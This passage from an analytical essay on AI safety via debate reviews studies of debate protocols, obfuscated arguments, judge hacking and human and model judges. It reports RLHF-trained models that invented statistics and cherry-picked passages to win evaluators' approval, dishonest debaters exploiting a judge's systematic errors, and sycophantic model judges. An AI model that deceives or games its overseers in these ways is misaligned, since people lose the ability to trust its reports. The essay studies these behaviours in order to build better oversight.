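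Human evaluators had three minutes and access to the story. They approved of the model's answers more often after it was trained, although the answers were hardly more accurate. With one of the two reward models, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model was better at inventing evidence and at picking out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to journals, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

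This result now looks much less general. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward model had never seen the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the model in training saw too little of the story to work out the answer. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, along with a newer model and some smaller fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They tested only one of the original settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training is safe. They accept that models rewarded for human approval have an incentive to mislead.

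For debate, the correction may be more useful than the original finding. Training against a judge who can't see the evidence produces plausible arguments, because plausibility is all the judge can assess. If the judge can see the evidence, being right becomes a good way to win. One of the original researchers defended hiding the stories by pointing out that the human judges in Khan and colleagues' debate experiment hadn't seen them either. But those judges had verified quotations, and in debates they also heard from an opponent.

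Even checking each claim wouldn't be enough. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how RLHF changes the ways an AI shopping assistant misleads people. One of these is paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. Before training, paltering harmed people's decisions about as much as unverified claims did, and after training it became more harmful. The statement that the fusion machine had a net loss of energy is also true but misleading.

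The fourth premise therefore fails as it stands. When speakers benefit from winning, seeming justified is a poor sign of being right unless somebody can expose the bad reasons. An opponent and verified evidence can expose some of them, which may be why human judges did better with debate than with consultancy in the hidden-story experiments. But then the judge is learning from whether a reason survives an attack, which the poll didn't measure.

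### From how people update to how a judge should

The fifth premise moves from what people do to what a judge ought to do. This step is risky because people also count the same report twice and are more likely to believe a statement when it is repeated, and a judge should do neither.

The best reply is that researchers trust deliberation enough that *DeliberationBench* uses the opinion changes in deliberative polls as a standard for AI influence. If the whole process deserves this trust, perhaps the way people respond to reasons within it does too.

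But the trust rests on the whole process, including the balanced briefing, the random sample and the chance to question competing experts. A habit that is harmless under those conditions can be harmful elsewhere. Being easily moved by a vivid example does little harm when the briefing has already covered the main arguments on both sides and the speaker has no reason to deceive. A debate judge with the same habit gets no such briefing, and the debaters may have a reason to deceive.

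A calculation with invented numbers shows how the habit could go wrong. Suppose that in a citizens' discussion, people back true claims with an example 60% of the time and false claims 30% of the time. An example then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3 = 2 in favour of the claim, so a listener would be right to give its mere presence some weight. Now suppose that listener judges a debate. The debater with the false answer makes three claims, each with an example. The debater with the right answer makes one claim with an example and uses its other turns for rebuttals without examples.

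| | Odds for the right answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| After one example for the right answer | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| After three examples for the false answer | 2 to 8 | 20% |

If debaters back every claim, true or false, with an example, the correct ratio is 1. The presence of examples should then have left this judge at 50%, and only their content and the rebuttals should have changed that. If a judge like this one handed out rewards, debaters would also learn to produce more examples, just as the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to write at length for a judge that favoured length.

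Goyal and colleagues never suggested that anyone should update in this way. They advise facilitators, who run the discussions but don't decide who is right, to encourage participants to support their positions with examples and evidence. Participants then hear more reasons, but may still find them unconvincing.

In AI debate, whoever writes the rules is the closest counterpart to a facilitator, so the advice naturally becomes a rule for debaters. The rule might require them to give a reason for every claim and say where it comes from. Neither side gets credit for complying, but the rule helps because a stated reason gives the opponent and the judge something to test. If a debater merely asserts that the 59 megajoules came from the heating equipment, the opponent can do little but deny it. But if the debater has to explain how the heating could produce such a reading, the opponent can answer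 that the figure is based on neutron counts, which measure the fusion reactions and not the energy the heating supplied.

When both debaters have to give reasons, the judge can't favour one of them simply for having some, and has to compare the reasons themselves. The distinction can therefore matter in practice, even though many judges may be impressed by reasons whatever the rules say. A rule that demanded a fixed number of examples would be worse, because it would force an honest debater with one decisive argument to add weaker ones.

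### What survives of the argument

The original argument doesn't support giving more weight to a statement that comes with a reason. It fails for speakers who gain by winning, and it doesn't show that a judge should update the way people do.

A narrower argument is stronger, and it relies more on the puzzle experiments than on the poll. People often give up a wrong answer for a right one when they can test the reason, even if they were confident in the wrong answer and everyone around them shared it. So debates should require reasons, preferably ones the judge can test, and how far the judge moves should depend on the result of the test. When the judge can't test a reason, the fact that a debater offered one is very little evidence that the debater is right.

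This narrower argument doesn't support the other half of the rule, that a judge should care less about novelty. The students who changed their answer from 10 cents did so because someone showed them a calculation they hadn't done.

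## What debate theory asks of a judge

The judges discussed so far read a whole debate and decide whose reasons are better. Much of debate theory is about how to make this unnecessary. If the rules make the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small claim, the judge can check that claim and ignore everything else. It would then hardly matter whether judges respond more to justification or to novelty, because they wouldn't have to weigh whole arguments.

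### Narrowing the dispute

Irving and colleagues describe the full case for an answer as a tree, in which every point branches into possible objections and every objection into possible replies. The tree is far too large to show a judge, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both debaters are strong and pick their best moves, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can't tell why a professional's move was good but can count the score once two professionals have finished the game.

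For example, Alice and Bob might debate the total of a ledger with eight entries: 12, 7, 9, 14, 3, 20, 6 and 11. The true total is 82, but Alice claims 92. To narrow the dispute, Alice has to split the entries behind each claim into two halves and give the total of each, and Bob picks the half he disputes. The judge may look up one entry at the end.

| Alice's claim | Her totals for the two halves | What Bob disputes |
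|---|---|---|
| All eight entries total 92 | 42 and 50 | The last four total 50 |
| The last four total 50 | 23 and 27 | The last two total 27 |
| The last two total 27 | 6 and 21 | The last entry is 21 |

The judge looks up the last entry, finds 11, and Bob wins. Alice's totals for the two halves have to add up to her previous claim, or the judge would notice, so she has to put the extra 10 in one of them each time. Bob only has to dispute that half. If Alice had given the true total, every half Bob could dispute would also have been correct, and he would have lost when the judge looked up the entry.

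The judge does three easy additions and one check, without adding up the whole ledger. Doubling the number of entries adds only one round, so a ledger with a million entries takes about 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers up to a very large limit. Alice gives a total, and Bob keeps choosing the half of the range where he thinks she miscounted, until only one number is left and the judge tests whether it is prime.

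### What a simple judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues also prove a general result about such games, using a polynomial-time algorithm in place of the human judge. The algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. On its own, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If a debater supplies an answer with a proof, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Each further round of replies lets the judge handle harder questions.

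If the number of rounds may also grow polynomially, debate can solve every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. In symbols, the answer to a question *q* is yes if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Here *H* is the judge, and an output of 1 means Alice wins. The formula means Alice has an opening *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she has an answer (*x*₂), and so on until the judge accepts her case.

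The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies its rule without error. The judge must also be able to trust the evidence the debaters reveal. As Irving and colleagues point out, it's useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. Real debaters don't play perfectly, so in practice the method also depends on refuting a lie being easier than telling one. Irving and colleagues call the mathematical result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve all of PSPACE.

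The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits that the judge, a small image classifier, couldn't see. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. The 88.9% result required the liar to commit to one wrong digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to commit and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the judge was right only 74.4% of the time.

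### Justification and novelty in this game

A debater in this game gets credit for a reason only if it breaks the claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and the judge can check whichever one the opponent disputes. In the debate about snakes, the debater who cites his uncle's corn snakes would have to explain how they show that all snakes lay eggs. The opponent would accept that corn snakes lay eggs but dispute that this shows all snakes do. If a debater cited the invented survey, the opponent would deny that it exists, and the judge could look for it.

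Sometimes the judge doesn't need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The debate has narrowed to whether a certain object in abstract algebra is unique. Both debaters agree that the object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard these terms can still see that the object must be unique. However, Irving and colleagues worry that a debater could hide a flaw in a step that looks logical.

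Adding reasons doesn't help a debater, because the opponent should win by showing that any one of them is false, even if the others sound convincing. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this rule unintuitive. The rule has to change when several pieces of weak evidence add up to a strong case. Each debater then states how confident they are in each piece, and the opponent can attack only overconfidence.

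Novelty matters, but only within the disputed claim. If Alice repeats herself instead of splitting her claim, she brings the judge no closer to something they can check. Changing the subject is worse. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice proposes Alaska for a holiday and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice can reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can reply that an express service takes only two weeks. But if Alice answers Bali by proposing Hawaii, she loses, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because she has abandoned Alaska. New arguments should also stop changing the judge's mind by the end. Irving and colleagues consider the debate a failure if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, which asking for the judge's opinion along the way can reveal.

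This works well for ledgers and proofs, where the parts determine the whole. Irving and colleagues are less sure about questions that require combining many lines of evidence. One debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge part of the summary, but they doubt that this works when combining the evidence is more complicated than adding it up.

The fusion debate might narrow from the 59 megajoules to the neutron counts and then to the calibration of a detector, none of which a lay judge can check. It could instead end with a sentence in a published report, which the judge can look up. The protocol makes the judge's task smaller, but the judge still has to weigh evidence, in this case by deciding how far to trust the report.

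### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate a judge needs to read. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the fewest bits (zeros or ones) of the question and transcript that the judge can read and still be sure of the right verdict.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten inferences, and the seventh is wrong. In a method called cross-examination, Alice writes out all ten and Bob writes "7". The judge then checks whether the seventh inference follows from the statements it relies on, without reading the other nine.

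In the mathematical version of debate, Alice's argument is a computation in which each step combines two earlier values. For *s* steps, the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 one-bit queries. With a million steps, the judge needs about 20 queries to read which step Bob pointed to, one to read the result Alice claimed for that step, and two to read the values that went into it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of queries needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. They say that a million-bit input takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That estimate is a little optimistic, because 20 is roughly the minimum for any question whose answer can depend on every bit. If the computation takes *n*³ steps for an input of *n* bits, their formula allows up to about 63 queries for a million bits,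 which is still very little to read.

These figures don't translate directly into human working time. A query reads a single bit, while a person might need an hour to check one step of a real argument. Alice also has to write out the whole computation, even though the judge reads almost none of it. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need as few queries.

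### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob wins the ledger debate because he can tell which half is wrong. In 2020, researchers had people debate physics problems and found that the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest side couldn't locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

An example from arithmetic shows how this can happen. Mathematicians have tests that can prove a huge number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose both debaters know from such a test that a number *N* isn't prime, but Alice has to argue that it is. She picks a number *X* and claims that *N* has no factors between 1 and *X*, and none from *X* up to the square root of *N*. If both claims were true, *N* would be prime. Bob knows that at least one of them is false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor, which may be practically impossible.

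So Bob has to guess. Alice then splits the range he picked in two, and he has to guess again. If only one factor lies below the square root, the chance that his range still contains it after ten splits is 1 in 1,024. If he guesses wrong even once, the debate ends with a true claim, and Alice wins.

The judge can't just believe Bob when he says that there must be a mistake somewhere. If Alice had a long and correct argument, a dishonest Bob could say the same thing. In this example, Bob could perhaps explain the test and show that factors are much harder to find than errors in the test. But in the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments often looked alike. Both were long, and an error in almost any step could ruin either of them.

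An opponent's silence is then very weak evidence for a claim. In the earlier calculation, silence multiplied the odds that a claim was true by 7. Suppose instead that an opponent never objects to a true argument and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw in a false one. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1,023/1,024), or about 1.001, so a judge would be seriously mistaken to treat an unrebutted argument as a tested one.

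### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its protocol, the debater with the right answer can expect the higher payoff even with only polynomial time. The method is called doubly efficient because the judge does much less work than the debaters.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) outlines how the method also allows for questions on which people disagree. Alice goes through a procedure that would answer the question, and at each step she states how probable the next result is. Bob can stop her at any step, and the judge then tests only the probability she stated there and gives the win to whoever was right about it.

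Suppose the question is whether a company's replies to customers are mostly polite, and the procedure goes through 5,000 of them. Alice says there is a 70% chance that a randomly chosen person would find reply 312 rude. Bob thinks the figure is far too high, so he stops her. The judge asks 100 people about reply 312 and nothing else. If 38 of them find it rude, Bob wins.

Alice can't hide a flaw here the way she hid the factor, because she has to set out every step, and Bob can check them all with about as much effort as she spent. But the method works only if the argument is short enough to write out in steps that people can judge. An expert's compact reason for an answer may become impossibly long when spelled out for a layperson, or the expert may rely on experience that no list of steps would capture. For such questions, the debaters still need a protocol that explores only part of the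 argument.

### A probability for every step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, says how probable each one is, without having to say which is false. Alice can then object that one of his probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim in the same way.

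Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true, and Bob knows that one is false but not which. He gives each step a 99.9% probability of being true. If we treat the steps as independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Bob has cast serious doubt on the whole argument while barely doubting any single step. Alice could object that a particular step deserves 100%, but raising it by 0.1 percentage points gains her almost nothing. To do better, she would have to know which step is false, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't know either.

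However, Bob could do the same to an honest argument. If all 1,000 steps are true and Alice needs every one, he can still bring her conclusion down to 37% by giving each step a probability of 99.9%, and she has no large error to point to. The protocol's guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps make little difference to the conclusion. For example, if Alice's conclusion needs any 900 of the 1,000 steps to be true, it is still practically certain when each has a probability of 99.9%.

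In effect, the protocol protects the judge from obfuscated arguments by sometimes rejecting correct ones. This is sensible if most true answers have at least one stable argument, but nobody knows whether they do. A long mathematical proof, for example, usually depends on every step. Still, when nobody can check all of a long argument, it deserves more trust if it would survive a few mistakes than if one would ruin it, even if the opponent has found none in either case. The polls' measures of justification don't capture this difference.

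So far this is mostly theory. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the 2024 experiments by Khan et al. and Kenton et al. used protocols similar to the original debate protocol, not the newer versions with probabilities.

### When the judge gets the last step wrong

All these protocols need somebody to answer the final question correctly. Theorists usually represent human judgement as an oracle, a box that returns the human answer to a question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the aim as solving broad classes of problems with few queries to this oracle. The mathematics shows how to use the answers efficiently, but can't show that they are right.

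*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes this dependence explicit. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. According to the short summary accompanying the paper, the argument that debate would reward the right behaviour relies on debate itself, a guarantee that the AI system explores enough strategies in training to find the good ones, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and "good human input". The sketch concludes that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

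Good human input is a demanding condition because a dishonest debater can choose where to lie. In the ledger debate, suppose the judge always misreads the 11 in the last entry as 21. Alice loses if she hides her extra 10 in any other entry, but if she hides it in the last one, Bob follows it there, the judge sees 21, and Alice wins. In a ledger with a million entries, a judge who misreads only one will still be wrong every time if Alice has learned in training which entry it is.

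According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. It reportedly argues that a judge should therefore be assessed by its reliability on the worst claims a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards, not by its average accuracy. Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2018, when they asked whether any reply would convince a judge who already believes a false opening statement.

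Human judges make errors that a debater could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment that tested this. Among the debates for which judges explained their decisions, 196 included an argument designed to exploit a bias, and the judges sided with the debater who used it in 121 (62%). The samples were small, but judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, which fits the idea that debates should end in something concrete.

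One proposed remedy is a jury. If each judge gets the final question wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three judges is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority of seven about 3%. But if all seven misread the 11 as 21, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Voudouris and colleagues therefore suggest juries of diverse judges, who are less likely to share a mistake, and warn that voting does not remove shared biases.

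They leave open how diverse a jury has to be, whether its members should discuss the case, how much weight to give their confidence, and whether to mix people with AI models. Discussion could help if one member can show the others the correct reading, as in the puzzle experiments, but it could also make their errors less independent.

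## Where human and machine judges differ

A jury of people and AI models would be most useful if they made different mistakes. They probably do, but the headline figures from the experiments comparing them are misleading, mainly because people and models began with very different chances of being right.

### People and models reading the same debates

Carro and colleagues, who ran the fusion debate, gave the same set of debates to human and model judges. The debates covered 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten topics, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers also made a copy of each debate with the arguments in the opposite order. They collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models.

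Each person judged one debate. They first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has achieved controlled fusion on Earth, and then chose between the two specific statements. Someone who thinks controlled fusion doesn't exist will tend to reject the 59-megajoule record too. The answer to the general question therefore shows whether a person had to overcome a mistaken belief, and the researchers kept the two groups roughly equal in size.

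In the main debate group of 92 people, 38 (41.3%) were right before reading the debate and 53 (57.6%) afterwards. Nineteen corrected a wrong answer and four gave up a right one. Another 80 people questioned a consultant instead. Of them, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence rose less in the debate group, from 58 to 68.

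The debate group started below chance (50%), so some of its gain could have come from people dropping a mistaken belief and guessing instead. Its final score of 53 out of 92 isn't significantly better than chance (*p* is about 0.18).

Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. With them included, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards, as 58 switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. The gain shrinks from 16 points to 10, but the evidence for it is much stronger, and the final accuracy is now clearly above chance. That accuracy is still modest, since about four in ten people chose the false statement after three rounds of argument.

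The models' results varied widely. When the researchers didn't tell the models what to believe, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.85% to 90.4%, while the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human judges and doubtful for weaker AI judges.

### Unequal starting points

GPT-5.2 was already right about 85% of the time, so it could gain at most 15 points, while the main human group could gain almost 59. A fairer comparison is the share of its wrong answers that each judge corrected and the share of its right answers that it gave up. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

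| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, main debate group | 41% | 58% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| People, all 324 | 48% | 59% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
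| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

By this measure, most of the commercial models corrected their errors about as often as people did, and all of them kept their right answers at least as often. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the largest share of its errors but still ended with slightly fewer right answers than it started with, because it had started with so many.

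The comparison is still rough. Many of the people were probably guessing, while a model that gets 90% of the questions right is likely to miss the hard or badly worded ones. No domain expert checked the statements. Each model also judged every pair of statements twice, once in each order, so GPT-5.2's 13 corrections may come from as few as seven questions.

Gemma's collapse came mostly from favouring whichever side it read first, rather than from falling for clever falsehoods. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 27.3% when it came second. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, showed the same bias, scoring 83.3% and 42.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect, so its decline must have another cause.

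The researchers also tried to give models the same starting point as people by telling them what to believe. The prompt assigned a true general belief half the time and a false one the other half, which brought initial accuracy down to around 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, close to the ten-point gain across all 324 people. Overall accuracy hardly changed for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

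Accuracy rose for people who started with a false belief but fell for models assigned one, a difference the averages don't show. Among people in the main group who held the false general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%. With a false assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% to 8%, and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%. The prompt asked the model to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that stuck to the falsehood may have been giving more weight to the first instruction rather than being stubborn.

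### Why another study favoured the models

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The study used 121 claims about COVID-19, including one that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Its 68 human judges, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, each judged several debates and could question the debaters. GPT-4o played both debaters and had reference sources to cite.

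Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. GPT-4o scored 69.8% as the judge after debate. The researchers then gave it personas based on the human participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With a persona, it scored 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't.

These are final scores, though, and Carro and colleagues' commercial models also finished well above people when the models used their own beliefs (79% to 96%, against 58% for the main human group). Across the studies, debate helps people, and capable models often end up more accurate anyway. The results differ when a model has to take on somebody's beliefs.

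This may depend on how directly the belief implies an answer. Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs that nearly settled the specific question, and the models' first answers matched those beliefs 87% of the time. Rahman and colleagues' personas left the model more room to use what it knew, since a persona who distrusts vaccines can still be right about cloth masks.

That would explain why the personas did little harm, but not why they raised accuracy by eight points. The personas probably didn't make the model judge more like people. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time would agree on about 61% of the claims even if their errors were unrelated. The result is also weak evidence about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, since GPT-4o was judging debates between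 copies of itself.

Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiment with hidden stories is the usual evidence that debate helps model judges as well as people. A model that can't see the story starts near chance and can learn a lot from the debaters' quotations, whereas the facts about fusion were probably in its training data. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. If so, newness to the judge matters a lot, and fewer arguments will be new to a model trained on most of the internet than to a layperson.

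The size of the gap in ability between judge and debater may also matter. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that, when no information was hidden from the judge, debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in the models they tested as judges. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater in ability, and Gemma too far below it. But people, who presumably had the largest gap, did benefit from debate. Carro and colleagues didn't vary the gap directly, and they call this reading tentative.

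### Juries of people and juries of models

To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted the verdicts they had given before any discussion. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 65.3%, the best human result in the study.

Most of that improvement comes from individuals changing their minds, not from voting. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent errors, their majority will be right 62.8% of the time. Voting added about four points, roughly what this calculation predicts.

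Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In another part of the experiment, people discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the experiments with logic puzzles, by contrast, one member with the right answer usually convinced the others because they could follow the proof. A juror who believes in the fusion record has no such proof and can only point to the three rounds of argument that everyone else has already read.

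Each model jury had three or seven judges, whose beliefs were assigned so that one side had a majority of one. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, neither voting nor discussion significantly improved accuracy. Making three copies reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The copies tended to conform. After a debate, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

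Conformity would do less damage if minorities held out when they were right. In the uniform panels they seemed to do the reverse:

| Panel | Minority judge gives up a right answer | Minority judge gives up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

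Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong position may have been the more persuasive one in the uniform panels. That would weaken the case for debate, which relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. However, the tendency in these panels was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The contrast between uniform and mixed panels is more secure, at least with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed judges also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may have come from the personas, the models or both.

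Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, where models compared ordinary answers instead of debates. They counted how often swapping the order of two answers made a judge's verdict inconsistent. Panels of different models had between 2% and 13% fewer inconsistencies than their best member. When copies of a single model debated among themselves before judging, they mostly became less consistent, although one of the two models tested improved on the hard comparisons.

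Combining people with models has so far helped little. When one person discussed a debate with two models that took opposite sides, people's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Accuracy among models that began with the true belief was 98.8% after the debate but fell to 88.4% after the discussion.

### Does a model respond to the argument or the advocate?

A model judge could side with the advocate who has the better points or with the one who writes more persuasively. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tried to separate the two in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, a study of AI models as legal decision-makers. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so each side had a serious case. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty AI judges,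 including some models counted twice because they were run with more and with less reasoning, decided between arguments by different advocates.

The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so an advocate should win about half its cases if skill makes no difference. The stronger advocate in the most lopsided pairing won 63% to 91% of its cases, depending on the judge.

A strong advocate might raise a point its opponent missed or express the same point better. Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. They then had two of the advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, each argue against itself, with only one side given the summary. If judges respond to content, the side with the summary should win more often.

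The summary helped, though not by much. GPT-4o with the summary beat GPT-4o without it in 56% to 68% of cases across four judges. For GPT-5.1, a stronger advocate that presumably needed less help, the range was 51% to 59%. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but only one result was statistically significant by itself.

Suttle and Lillis also compared American and Irish cases. Models tend to know more American law than Irish law, so a judge that can assess legal content should distinguish strong from weak advocates better in American cases. The advocate's identity mattered more in the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the difference was significant in only 13. Content seems to have some influence on model judges, but they don't claim to know how much.

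Their experiment also cannot separate justification from novelty. The lawyers' arguments may have helped because the judge hadn't thought of them, or because they were better reasons than GPT-4o would have found by itself. To tell which, one would have to give the judge the lawyers' arguments in advance and see whether an advocate who repeated them still had an advantage.

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, little better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently rated GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. The models may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value, but it is hard to be sure with two raters who disagreed so often.

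### Order, quantity and authority

A judge's verdict shouldn't depend on which side it reads first. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 11% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 did so in 14% to 18%, and GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning in 58%, about what random verdicts would produce. Some judges consistently favoured the first side and others the second. Many had no overall preference but still gave different verdicts on the same case when the order changed.

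The order of the answers matters more when the choice is close. In Feng and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when a single model had written them all. The figures for human graduates were 15% and 33%. Different people judged the two orders, however, so the human figures include ordinary disagreement between individuals and don't show how often one person would change a verdict because of the order.

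Models also differ in how they respond to quantity. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used in training favoured long critiques. In the legal cases, the side that made more separate points won 55% to 59% of the time when Qwen models judged, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. No single tactic therefore works on every judge, though a debater in training may only have to persuade one.

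The evidence on authority is weaker. In law, the standard appeal to authority is to cite a precedent. Across all the judges combined, arguments that opened with a precedent did better than those that opened with the wording of the law, but with Gemini 3 Pro they did worse. As Suttle and Lillis point out, advocates can cite a strong precedent only when there is one, and then they probably have a strong case anyway. The correlation therefore doesn't show that models defer to authority.

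Models can also defer to whoever is talking to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first decided cases without hearing any arguments. It changed its conclusion in 11% to 18% of cases when it reread the facts with an argument for the other side, and in 55% to 66% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. A debate reduces the problem because the judge hears two opposing sides and can't agree with both.

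A judge can also resist persuasion without being good at evaluating arguments. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning looked like one of the hardest judges to sway when it was given arguments for both sides, but it changed its answer 82% of the time when it was given an argument for only one side. It had seemed independent because it could hardly distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

### Belief and confidence in human judges

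Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) report in *Cognition* that what people already believe about an everyday argument's conclusion affects how good they think the argument is more than its actual quality does. A judge is entitled to start from a prior belief, since the odds rule requires a starting point. But if that belief also makes a weak argument seem strong, the judge has counted the belief twice.

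In Carro and colleagues' main group, debate reduced the influence of prior belief without removing it. People with the true general belief were 42 points more accurate than the others on the specific question before the debate and 26 points more accurate afterwards. Rahman and colleagues found almost no gap between sceptics and the mainstream group, even before debate. The sceptics' accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% and the mainstream group's from 64.2% to 71.1%, perhaps because general scepticism about COVID-19 had little bearing on which specific claims were true.

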